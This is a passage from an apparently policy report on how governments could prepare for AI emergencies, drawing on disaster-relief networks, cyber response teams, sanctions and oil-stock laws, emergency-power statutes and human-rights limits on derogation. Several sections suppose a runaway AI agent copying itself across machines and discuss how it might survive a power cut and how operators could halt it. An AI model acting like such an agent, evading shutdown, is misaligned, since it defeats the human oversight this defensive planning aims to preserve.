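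In its *Ex-post evaluation of the European Union's Civil Protection Mechanism*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, instead proposes that one authority take command of each crisis and allocate the available forces. That might save time, but it could also make governments slower to ask for help, since they would have to accept an outside commander.

### UN teams and common rescue standards

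After an earthquake, dozens of foreign teams may arrive at a damaged airport within a day. UN Disaster Assessment and Coordination (UNDAC) teams help the local authorities send them to the right places. They assess what people need and set up a centre where arriving teams register and receive assignments. UNDAC's 2006 handbook, *Mobilization and mission*, describes the team as a tool for the affected government, which can request it.

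The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, can send a team anywhere within 24 to 48 hours, at no charge to the affected country. It draws on more than 230 emergency managers from over 80 countries, who keep their ordinary jobs between missions. After an earthquake in Indonesia in 2009, the first member left within hours and the whole team had arrived 13 hours later, according to UN News' *UN disaster teams reach 1,000th deployment* (2009). OCHA has deployed just over 275 teams since 1993, according to an undated page from the office, so the 1,000 in the UN News title probably counts individual people.

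The teams can work together only if they use the same methods. The International Search and Rescue Advisory Group (INSARAG), a UN-backed network, sets common standards for finding people in collapsed buildings. Assessors from other countries test whether a team can deploy quickly, follow the shared method, work with the national authorities and run a reception centre. They classify the team as light, medium or heavy, so a government that asks for a heavy team knows roughly what will arrive. By the end of 2025, 60 teams had passed, according to INSARAG's *Annual Overview 2025* (2026).

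These standards have survived severe political conflict. In December 2025, Russian, Estonian and British teams took part in the same earthquake exercise in South Africa. Assessors also reclassified teams from Ukraine, Belarus and China that year. These governments did not need to trust each other's intentions to agree on how to mark a searched building.

### Political crises in the EU

Some crises need decisions by ministers as well as equipment. For these, EU governments have the Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements, which have three modes:

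- In monitoring mode, officials share existing reports on a web platform.
- In information-sharing mode, EU institutions also write joint assessments of the crisis.
- In full activation, the government that chairs the Council of the EU convenes the affected countries, EU institutions and experts, and prepares proposals for ministers.

That government decides when to move to full activation, and any member state can ask it to. Croatia held the chair when COVID-19 emerged. It started information-sharing on 28 January 2020, two days before WHO declared an emergency, and moved to full activation on 2 March, nine days before Tedros used the word "pandemic". Croatia could move early partly because the lower mode produced only reports. Full activation did not stop several EU countries from restricting mask exports and closing their borders in the following weeks, because it brings governments together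 without giving anyone power over them.

The EU treaties also contain a solidarity clause, which obliges members to help a country hit by a terrorist attack or a disaster. No government is known to have taken the formal political step of invoking it, although member governments have used the ordinary request procedure hundreds of times.

### Computer emergency teams

Cybersecurity specialists have responded to incidents by sharing information and asking one another for help since 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the early internet. The US government responded by funding the first computer emergency team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Most countries now have at least one. Teams send each other the details needed to recognise malicious software, and ask foreign teams to help disconnect machines that are attacking their networks. Many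 teams label messages with a colour that shows how widely the recipient may share them.

When attackers flooded Estonian government, bank and news sites with traffic in 2007, Estonia's computer emergency response team got help from counterparts in Finland, Germany and elsewhere. The teams did not need to agree on whether Russia was responsible, which governments argued about for much longer.

The EU has two formal networks for this cooperation. National teams exchange technical information through the first. Above it is EU-CyCLONe, which connects the national authorities that manage cyber crises. It began in 2020 and gained a legal basis in 2023. Its members assess large incidents together, coordinate their responses and advise ministers. EU law defines a large-scale incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states, which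 is close to the working definition of an AI emergency. Technical teams can help each other without waiting for anyone to decide that an incident meets the EU definition.

A 2025 law added a cybersecurity reserve, under which the EU pays private companies in advance to be ready to help. A government can request their engineers after a serious attack. The reserve would be a useful model for AI, where companies employ most of the experts.

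Trust breaks down more easily in cybersecurity than in search and rescue. FIRST, the main global association of computer emergency teams, suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine. A foreign engineer inside a government network may learn how to attack it, whereas a foreign rescuer learns little of military value from a collapsed apartment block. Foreign help in an AI emergency would raise the same problem.

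### What makes a request easy

Requesting help doesn't assign blame, so a government can ask for it while denying responsibility or without knowing what happened. In 2024, Charter members supplied images of six oil spills without having to establish who had caused them.

Asking for help also does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, so even a modest probability of a real emergency justifies it. The requesting country can decline offers or send a team home. Its consent makes the arrangement easier for other governments to accept, because accepting it sets no precedent for intervening without permission.

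These networks respond quickly mostly because of work done years earlier. Satellite operators have already agreed to supply free images, and rescue teams have passed their tests. Without such preparation, help can make things worse. *Introduction to International Disaster Law* (Bookmiller, 2025) describes relief operations in which ball gowns, expired medicines and unqualified volunteers arrived at one border crossing while officials at another blocked everything. An AI emergency might create a similar problem if hundreds of well-meaning engineers asked for passwords.

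### Overuse, free riding and refusal

A network that is easy to activate can be overused. The Charter's annual report argues that users normally activate it only for major disasters, because the 17 activations for natural disasters among the year's 50 deadliest were all for the 30 deadliest. This is weak evidence, since most of that year's 85 activations were for less deadly events. But deaths are an imperfect measure of need, because a flood that kills nobody can still destroy a town. Slower service would be a better sign of overuse, and the 2024 report found performance similar to the year before.

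Shortages are easier to demonstrate. The European Commission (2025) reports that 18 requests for firefighting help from 11 countries pushed Europe's shared capacity to its limits in the summer of 2025.

A country that expects free help may also spend less on its own defences. This is hard to prove, but the EU's budget shows that response can crowd out prevention. Between 2017 and 2022, the Mechanism's annual spending on prevention roughly doubled, while its spending on response rose about 21-fold. The Commission acknowledged in its evaluation that the focus on response sometimes came at the expense of prevention and preparedness. An AI network could limit free riding by giving priority to countries that keep proper records and have a working contact point, but it would then be slowest to help the poorest countries.

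A government can also refuse help. Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in May 2008. The ruling generals kept most foreign relief workers out of the worst-hit area for about three weeks, while American and French ships waited offshore with supplies. Governments can have better reasons to refuse. After its 2023 earthquake, Morocco accepted government rescue teams from only four countries, saying that too many uncoordinated arrivals would be counterproductive.

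These networks are least useful when the response requires coercion. Firefighters don't need to overpower a forest's owner to put out a fire, but someone who deliberately runs a dangerous AI agent will not request help in stopping it, and neither will a government that protects that person.

### The planned disaster treaty

Governments are negotiating a treaty that might make refusal harder. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly decided to conclude, by the end of 2027, a binding agreement on protecting people in disasters. The negotiators are working from 18 draft articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2016. Bookmiller explains that a working group is supposed to produce a consolidated text by the end of 2026.

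Under the draft, a country would have to seek outside help if a disaster clearly exceeded its capacity. Help would still require its consent, but it could not withhold that consent arbitrarily. These are among the most disputed provisions. *International Disaster Law* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that states have insisted on their right to request and consent to help, and on having no obligation to provide it. The final text may therefore require a country to seek help that other states are free to refuse.

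The draft could apply to some AI emergencies because it defines a disaster by its results, such as widespread loss of life or large-scale damage that seriously disrupts society, and does not require a natural cause. A failure of AI providers that closed hospitals across a country might qualify. The definition would not cover a near miss or an AI agent that was spreading but had not yet done much damage, although help would be most valuable at that stage.

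### Requesting help with an AI emergency

An AI assistance network could start with a short list of things that governments are likely to need.

| Request | What the helpers would do | Who might supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forensic help | Preserve records, trace an agent's route and search for remaining copies | Computer emergency teams, security companies, cloud providers |
| Model evaluation | Test whether a suspected model can do what officials fear | AI security institutes, independent research groups |
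| Staff | Repair systems and relieve exhausted local engineers | Governments, AI and software companies |
| Computing power | Search large volumes of records and run defensive models | Cloud companies, national computing centres |

Investigators can need a lot of computing power, as OpenAI's search for the Medicare breach showed. A company could also agree in advance to give them a model without the safety filters that hampered Hugging Face. Evaluating a suspected model would be useful even if the model were cleared, because investigators could then look elsewhere, just as rescuers can move on when an image shows an undamaged town.

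Wilkinson and colleagues propose cross-border rapid-response teams of technical experts, who would diagnose the threat, help contain it and, ideally, coordinate the international response. They consider the most viable host to be the network of AI security institutes, which already has ties to developers. The teams would begin with allied countries that already share intelligence. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest regional crisis hubs and shared forensic facilities for countries that can't afford their own.

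Starting with allies would be quicker, and the suspension of Russian cyber teams suggests that a wider group might break up under pressure. But the first serious incident may involve a Chinese model or a country outside any alliance, and China was not a founding member of the institutes' network. As in search and rescue, countries could agree on a common test for AI response teams without forming a joint team. To pass, a team might have to start work within six hours, preserve evidence, follow the host government's instructions and leave without copying its data. American and Chinese teams could both qualify, and a country in trouble could choose which to invite.

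The institutes would also need more staff. An AI failure could hit many countries on the same day, and each government would want to keep its experts at home, just as European governments kept masks for themselves in 2020. A central reserve of paid specialists, like the EU's cybersecurity reserve, would be more dependable than promises to lend people who already have urgent work.

Consent would be more complicated than after an earthquake. Australia could have invited foreign experts to examine its Medicare portal, but OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done. An AI network would need companies to join as suppliers before an incident and agree on which records they would hand over. The company whose model caused the problem would often be the most helpful, but it shouldn't be the only investigator, because it would have an interest in the findings. Governments could borrow rules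 on payment, command and liability from the 1986 nuclear assistance treaty.

In the port example, a Dutch duty officer could ask on Monday morning for two forensic teams and extra computing power. The teams could do much of the work remotely, so they might start that afternoon, a day before any international body declared an emergency. They could trace the copies, warn the other ports and help willing owners clean their machines, but they could not compel the two data-centre owners who refused to disconnect.

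## National powers that an international declaration could switch on

An international declaration cannot by itself shut down a computer. In the port example, Dutch ministers would need a power under Dutch law to force the two reluctant data-centre owners to disconnect. A legislature can grant that power in advance, to be triggered by a decision made abroad. Governments already have laws like this for enforcing UN sanctions and releasing emergency oil stocks.

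### UN sanctions

Security Council sanctions bind governments, but the banks and traders that must stop doing business with the target answer to national law. In the United States, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 deals with this by letting the President restrict or prohibit economic relations and communications with foreign countries when the Council calls on the United States to apply non-military measures. Breaking such an order is a crime. Congress does not have to vote on each set of sanctions, so the President can act on the day of the Council's decision.

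The word "may" in the UN Participation Act lets the President choose whether to enforce Security Council sanctions, and Congress can take that power back. President Johnson used the Act in 1967 to ban trade with Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. In 1971 Congress let American companies buy Rhodesian chrome again, which put the United States in breach of its obligations under the UN Charter until 1977. A federal appeals court accepted that this was a breach but held that Congress was entitled to commit it.

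Britain's United Nations Act 1946 lets the government issue an order containing whatever it considers "necessary or expedient" to apply such measures when the Council calls for them. Parliament sees the order but does not vote on it. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury used the Act to freeze the assets of suspected terrorists, who then needed official permission to receive money even for living costs.

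In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down the Treasury's main order. Resolution 1373 required states to freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, but the British order also covered people whom the Treasury only had reasonable grounds to suspect. The court held that the general words of the 1946 Act did not let ministers go further than the Council had asked when the effect on people's rights was so severe. It also struck down part of a second order, which froze the assets of people on a UN list without giving them an effective way to challenge the listing in court. Two weeks later Parliament passed a temporary law to keep the terrorism freezes in force.

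An AI law that let ministers do "whatever is necessary" after an international declaration would be open to the same challenge. Parliament would be safer listing the permitted measures, such as ordering a data-centre owner to disconnect particular machines, and limiting them to the system named in the declaration. Ministers could not then use a declaration about one runaway agent to shut down an unrelated model.

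Clear wording in a national law can make an international decision take effect automatically. Under regulations made through Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, people the UN lists become subject to the matching British sanctions at once, without a minister's decision. The Act provides for this explicitly, so courts do not have to infer it from general words.

### Emergency oil

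Arab oil producers cut exports in 1973, and the following year a group of industrial countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program. Its members must hold emergency stocks, now equal to at least 90 days of net oil imports. The treaty also sets a trigger, which is a loss of supply equal to at least 7% of the group's normal consumption.

The staff of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which runs the program, decide whether a shortage has reached that figure. Governments have about eight days to review the finding. Every member must then carry out the emergency measures within 15 days, unless a special majority votes to stop or change them. A hesitant or divided group of governments would therefore respond by default, whereas a similar group in the Security Council would usually do nothing.

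Governments have preferred to agree on each release separately, and none of the first five used the 7% procedure.

| Decision | Cause | Days since the cause began | Oil made available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 January 1991 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | 168 | 2.5 million barrels a day, including savings in consumption |
| 2 September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 4 | 60 million barrels |
| 23 June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 128 | 60 million barrels |
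| 1 March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 5 | About 63 million barrels |
| 1 April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 36 | 120 million barrels |
| 11 March 2026 | War in the Middle East | 11 | 400 million barrels |

The two fastest decisions took less than a week, while the treaty's procedure could have taken 23 days. Voluntary agreement was quick because the oil was already in storage and governments wanted to use it. Agreement was slow in 1990 partly because other producers had replaced much of the lost oil, so a long delay doesn't always mean a system has failed. An AI agreement would similarly depend on what companies and governments had prepared beforehand.

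The matching US law is the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. In general, the President may sell oil from the national reserve in a crisis only after finding that a severe supply interruption or the country's obligations under the International Energy Program require it. An international obligation can therefore replace the domestic test of a severe interruption, but the President must still make the finding.

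The 1975 Act also gives oil companies a defence against antitrust and breach-of-contract claims if they follow an approved emergency plan. AI companies would need similar protection. Without it, rivals that agreed to suspend a service might face an antitrust case, and customers such as hospitals could sue them for breaking their contracts.

### WHO declarations in domestic law

A PHEIC declaration has a small role in US quarantine law. Under rules adopted in 2017, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can detain some infected people who are not yet contagious if their disease would be likely to cause a "public health emergency". A PHEIC declared by WHO's Director-General is one of several ways to meet the rules' definition of that phrase, but the CDC still decides whether to detain anyone.

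Even this weak link led Texas and Oklahoma to sue in January 2023 to have the references to WHO removed. They argued that the rule surrendered American authority over public health. An AI law that let a foreign body's decision shut down an American data centre would meet much stronger opposition.

Contracts can have international triggers too, though drafters may prefer numerical thresholds to a formal declaration. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if an epidemic met set conditions on deaths and spread, so that the bank could send the money to poor countries. The bonds paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but the conditions were met only at the end of March 2020, two months after WHO's declaration. They paid nothing for the 2018–20 Ebola outbreak in the Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died in other countries. The precise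 conditions made the contract predictable but excluded a severe epidemic that the drafters had not anticipated.

### How tightly to connect a declaration to a power

A legislature can give a declaration automatic effect, let ministers choose whether to act on it, or merely require them to consider acting.

| Link | Existing example | After the international decision | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
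| Automatic effect | UN listings under British sanctions regulations | The measure applies at once | A mistake abroad takes effect at home before anyone checks it |
| Optional power | US United Nations Participation Act | The President may act | The President may do nothing |
| Duty to consider | US law on psychotropic drugs | Officials must check whether existing controls are enough | The check may be slow or superficial |

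The drug law requires somewhat more than consideration. When a UN commission restricts a psychotropic drug, the US health secretary must compare existing American controls with the new requirement. If those controls fall short, officials must start to tighten them.

The choice between an automatic order and a ministerial decision matters most when an incident is growing quickly. If stray copies of an agent double every six hours and ministers take 18 hours to decide, they will face eight times as many copies as they would have with an automatic order. But an automatic order based on a false alarm could close a working port before the responsible minister had read the declaration.

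Measures that take effect automatically should therefore be cheap and easy to undo, such as preserving records or searching for a named agent. US stock exchanges already use automatic triggers where more money is at stake. Trading stops for 15 minutes, without an official's approval, if the S&P 500 falls 7% early enough in the day, as happened four times in March 2020. Ministers should still decide on measures that could cut off hospitals, because they will know better than an international body which local services depend on a system.

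For measures between those extremes, legislators could borrow from the oil treaty and let an order take effect after, say, three hours unless a minister blocks it. The minister would have time to catch an obvious mistake, but would have to block the order openly, and an open decision is harder to leave unexplained than a failure to act.

### The constitutional objection

Letting an international body trigger domestic powers raises a fair concern about accountability, because voters cannot remove WHO's Director-General or the ambassadors on the Security Council. In the United States, critics also argue that the Constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress, does not let Congress delegate any of it to an international organisation.

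American courts have sometimes declined to enforce international decisions as domestic law. After the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, the treaty's parties made decisions about a pesticide. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to treat those decisions as enforceable domestic law, partly because doing so would raise serious constitutional problems. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court likewise held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts.

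But writing a rule that depends on an outside event is different from letting outsiders write the rule. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld a law that revived restrictions on British trade once the President had proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with American shipping. Congress had written the restrictions, and the President had confirmed the event. By the same reasoning, Congress could list the exact measures available in an AI emergency and let the President use them after confirming that an international declaration met the conditions in the law.

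That design resolves most of the legal objection but makes the response somewhat slower. The political objection would remain, since US officials rejected even amendments that left the WHO's recommendations voluntary. A more acceptable law might treat an international declaration as one of several triggers, alongside a finding by an American agency, so that no foreign body could start or prevent the response on its own.

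Britain's Parliament faces fewer legal limits than Congress, but *Ahmed* shows that British courts expect it to be explicit about severe measures. US courts read emergency law the same way. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law allowing presidents to "regulate" imports did not allow them to impose tariffs. A government that relied on similarly general wording to close a data centre might lose in court during the emergency.

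### What governments can do to AI models now

The United States has already forced an AI company to withdraw models, without an international declaration or a law written for AI emergencies. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

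Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or gives foreigners access to it. AI developers have foreign customers and staff, which may explain how an export law could also remove a model from the American market. Officials can impose these controls quickly, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. But the controls are a poor substitute for an emergency law because they would not clearly let officials make a data-centre owner disconnect a stray AI agent, or keep an AI service running for hospitals.

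The withdrawal also fit poorly with the administration's stated policy. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to burden AI companies with heavy regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the order gave several agencies until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose their models to the government. Companies now know that the government can use compulsion even when its published AI policy is voluntary, but they do not know what would lead it to do so again. Clear triggers for compulsion would help both companies and the public.

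China has begun to include AI in its general emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. According to Zhang and colleagues, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that require monitoring and prevention. The Emergency Response Law also allows authorities to control equipment and electricity supplies in some public-security emergencies. China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary limits on network communications in particular areas with the approval of the State Council, the central government.

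These powers are broad enough to stop many AI systems, but officials wrote most of them for other dangers. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for AI emergencies underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply when a system reaches set levels of dangerous capability. These commitments would work like pre-delegated powers inside a company, because staff would already know which result required them to act.

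The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn, backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine should persuade a company that sells in Europe, but it would have little effect on an anonymous group running copies of an open-weight model, because the group may have no turnover and no European office.

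Britain has no equivalent power written for AI models, but its Civil Contingencies Act 2004 may be the better tool for a sudden crisis. The Act covers events, inside or outside the country, that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications, transport, money, food or health services. That includes both the port example and a failure of the main AI providers. Ministers can then make temporary regulations to prohibit activities or take over property. During COVID-19, they chose to use public health laws instead of this power. The Act does not make an international declaration a trigger, but ministers could cite one as evidence.

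### The US Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026, may be the best chance to clarify American powers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology work and the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

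The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026), so its report should be due around the start of February 2027. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that the Force's brief reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how Washington responds to them.

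Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, may be well placed to receive warnings of foreign attacks. But the Force must also keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Reuters. A group with that task may hesitate to recommend powers that could shut down the leading American models.

The Force's starting point is also voluntary. It will build on a White House accord with technology companies, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Those measures might prevent an incident, but they would not establish who could order a halt during one.

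Open Magazine reports that the executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" kept the existing statutory definition but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose an updated one to Congress. A narrow definition could exclude simple agents from a later emergency law, as it could from the US–China channel.

### Powers worth preparing

Wilkinson and colleagues propose that governments create domestic crisis powers with predefined triggers, subject to democratic accountability. They also want governments to have the technical means to use those powers, including procedures for shutting down models, circuit breakers that interrupt a system automatically, and ways to distribute software fixes quickly. An international declaration could be one of the triggers. Preparing nationally is sensible because a country could use these powers even if no international body agreed to act.

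Wasinger and Yang propose a more detailed American version. The government could halt dangerous computing if it faced an independently verified, imminent threat to human existence and had no safer alternative. A law would set the triggers in advance. Courts and Congress would review any order, which would expire automatically. They also want a "firewall" to isolate dangerous foreign AI systems from American networks.

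Their threshold, a threat to human existence, would keep the power from becoming routine, but it is too high for most emergencies governments are likely to face. The port example and a three-day failure of the main AI providers both threaten patients and trade, but not human existence. A single power strong enough to respond to an extinction threat would need such a high threshold, but legislators could instead create several smaller powers with lower thresholds and connect each to a declaration in a different way.

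| Measure | Who would carry it out | Suitable link to a declaration | Harm if the alarm is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve records and search for a named agent | Developers and cloud companies | Automatic | Small costs and some risk to privacy |
| Suspend the agent's accounts | Cloud companies | Starts after a few hours unless ministers block it | A legitimate customer loses service |
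| Disconnect particular machines | Data-centre owners | Ministers choose | Ports or businesses stop working |
| Withdraw a model from service | Its developer | Ministers choose | Every user of the model loses it |
| Reserve computing power for hospitals and other essential services | AI and cloud companies | Ministers choose | Other customers lose capacity |
| Check orders for synthetic DNA more strictly | DNA suppliers | Ministers must decide within a day | Medical research slows down |

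The fifth measure is the power to keep some services running and decide who gets them first, which governments would need if the main providers failed. It is easy to forget because most proposals concentrate on stopping AI.

### Why companies must be able to stop their own models

The June withdrawal worked because Anthropic could take its own models out of service, so officials did not have to find the right machines in a data centre or work out how to turn them off without harming other customers. A government can order a halt in minutes, but the order may achieve little for hours if the company has no practised way to carry it out.

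Cutting the power to an AI agent's machine might not stop the agent, because large computing services are built to survive failures and their software may restart the work on another machine. A proper halt would also cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, prevent automatic restarts and save the records that investigators need. If a developer sells access through other companies' clouds, those companies must act as well.

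Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed in 2012 how badly an unpractised halt can go. Its faulty software began sending millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. Engineers who did not understand the fault removed new code from several machines, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Cutting the electricity is not a reliable fallback either. Wasinger and Yang point out that data centres have backup generators, and therefore propose requiring operators to be able to shut down their own systems on a lawful order. They also propose building features into advanced chips that could verify a chip's location and disable it. These features might work on a stolen chip or against an operator who refused to obey, but an attacker who learned to use them could cause an emergency by switching off hospitals and ports.

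Starting with the companies would be safer. A law could require each large developer and cloud company to rehearse a halt several times a year, report how long it took, and keep someone on duty with the authority to order a halt. Regulators would then know before an incident whether a company could stop a model in five minutes or five hours. They could also require an option to move hospitals to another service before a halt, which would make ministers less afraid to use the power.

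## Preventing abuse of emergency powers

A government could use an AI emergency as an excuse for things it already wanted to do, such as silencing critics or taking over a foreign company's computers. The international body that declared the emergency could also enlarge its own authority and keep it after the danger had passed. Human rights law has dealt with abuse by governments for decades. There is much less law on abuse by international bodies, and part of it grew out of a dispute over a Saudi businessman's frozen assets.

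### How a government may suspend rights

More than 170 countries belong to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and 46 European countries belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. Both treaties let a government derogate, which means formally and temporarily suspending some of its obligations. Article 4 of the Covenant and Article 15 of the Convention set similar conditions:

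1. The emergency must threaten "the life of the nation". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) explains that this means a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community, though it may be confined to one region. Under the Covenant, the government must also officially proclaim the emergency.
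2. Each measure must be strictly necessary. A government cannot derogate if its ordinary powers would be enough.
3. The measures must not break the country's other international obligations. The Covenant also forbids measures that discriminate solely by race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.
4. Some rights always remain in force. Both treaties protect the right to life and prohibit torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, even in an emergency. The Covenant adds several others, including freedom of thought and religion.
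5. The government must tell the other parties what it has suspended and why. The Covenant requires this immediately. Under the Convention, 12 days has been quick enough and three months too slow.

The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, interprets it strictly in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). The committee thinks governments can generally handle a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident without derogating, because the Covenant already allows ordinary limits on movement and assembly. It also complains that governments have failed to notify other countries of emergencies, and that it has sometimes learned of one only by chance while reviewing a country's routine report.

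These rules would protect speech better than they would protect an AI company. Cutting off a country's internet restricts freedom of expression, so a government would have to justify it under the ordinary limits on that freedom or derogate. But the Covenant contains no general right to property. A protocol to the European Convention does protect companies' property, but lets governments control its use in the general interest. In the port example, Dutch ministers could probably order the two data-centre owners to disconnect their machines without derogating.

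How early a government may act is a harder question. In 1984 the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists brought 31 legal experts to Siracusa, Italy, because governments were often using emergencies as a pretext. Their non-binding conclusions, the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), reject measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger". The European Court is more flexible and does not require a state to wait for disaster. Under either approach, a 5% chance that a danger is real might justify an international alert but would be a weak basis for suspending rights.

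### What courts check

Judges rarely contradict a government that says it faces an emergency, because they assume that national authorities know the situation better. But after army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined cases before the Court did, found no emergency that justified the derogation. In 2008 Armenia declared an emergency during protests over an election and stopped an opposition newspaper from publishing. The Court reached a similar conclusion about that emergency, but not until 2021.

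Courts examine the measures themselves more closely. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated from the right to liberty so it could indefinitely detain foreign terrorism suspects it could not deport. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Court accepted that there was an emergency but held that the detentions were disproportionate because they discriminated against foreigners, as EachOther, a British human rights website, explains. British citizens also posed a terrorist threat, and the government had not found it necessary to detain them in the same way. Britain's highest court had reached the same conclusion in 2004, and Parliament replaced the detention power the following year.

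The same reasoning would be useful in an AI emergency. If a government blocked a Chinese model, citing a dangerous fault, but left an American model with the same fault running, judges could reasonably doubt that safety was the reason.

### Derogations during COVID-19

*Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss, 2024) counted 23 states that made 92 derogations from the Covenant between January 2020 and June 2021. More than 100 countries declared emergencies, so at least 70 did so without derogating. Many of them may have acted lawfully, because the Covenant allows ordinary limits on some rights to protect public health. But other governments received no formal notice of what these countries were restricting or for how long.

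Chaudhry and colleagues then compared 139 countries. Those that derogated had an 86–89% predicted probability of putting proper time limits on their emergency measures, compared with 66% for the others. There was only weak evidence that derogating countries discriminated less. The abstract also says that countries that did not derogate were more likely to violate the rights that can never be suspended, but the detailed results show no measurable difference.

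Even the result on time limits doesn't show that derogating restrained governments, since those that planned short measures may have been more willing to report them. A related paper, *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that derogations were associated with less abuse in countries where democracy was stable, but not always in countries where it was eroding and people most needed protection.

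International statements may also encourage governments to restrict rights. Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, found that states were more likely to derogate as WHO issued more statements about the disease. Guatemala, the first to do so, cited WHO's emergency declaration. This may have been a sensible response to good information, but a government looking for an excuse could have cited the same declaration. *Provoking Barriers*, a study of the 2014 Ebola outbreak, argues that declaring an emergency may lead to more travel and trade barriers if states face no consequences for ignoring WHO's advice.

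An AI declaration should therefore state which measures it does not support. For example, it could name the AI system involved and state that no evidence supported cutting off public internet access. A government could still cut off access, but its courts would have an expert finding to use against it.

### The plea of necessity

A government can plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation outside human rights law. Under rules that the International Law Commission completed in 2001, breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of other countries. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea, and a state whose plea succeeds may still have to pay compensation.

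Courts apply these conditions strictly. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, citing environmental dangers. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the dangers were too uncertain and that Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. Rulings can also be unpredictable. After Argentina's financial collapse in 2001, one arbitration tribunal rejected the country's plea of necessity, while another accepted it for part of the same crisis.

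The plea of necessity would work poorly in an AI emergency. The country that hosted the dangerous system might be denied the plea because its poor regulation had contributed to the danger, and arbitrators would decide years later whether a shutdown had been the only option. A treaty that listed permitted measures in advance would give governments more certainty.

### The security exception in trade law

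Trade obligations are easier to escape. The World Trade Organization's main agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The agreement on services has a matching exception, which could cover a ban on foreign AI services.

Russia relied on the exception to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that each government alone could judge its own security, and that a trade panel had no power to review the decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that the exception left the judgement to each member.

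In 2019, the World Trade Organization panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* held that judges could decide for themselves whether an emergency existed. A state also had to describe its security interests in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly related to those interests. Beyond that, the state could decide what was necessary. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency.

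The ruling leaves governments wide discretion but excludes some pretexts. In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels rejected American claims that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to a body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

A government that wanted to shut out a rival's AI products could cite an international declaration as proof of an emergency. Drafters could reduce this risk by stating that a declaration does not by itself establish an emergency "in international relations", since a software fault can harm several countries without being a conflict between them.

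### Yassin Kadi and the UN blacklist

In October 2001 a Security Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people associated with al-Qaida and the Taliban. The EU then froze his assets, as the Council required. Kadi could not see the evidence or challenge the listing before an independent body. A Canadian judge later compared people on the list to the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*.

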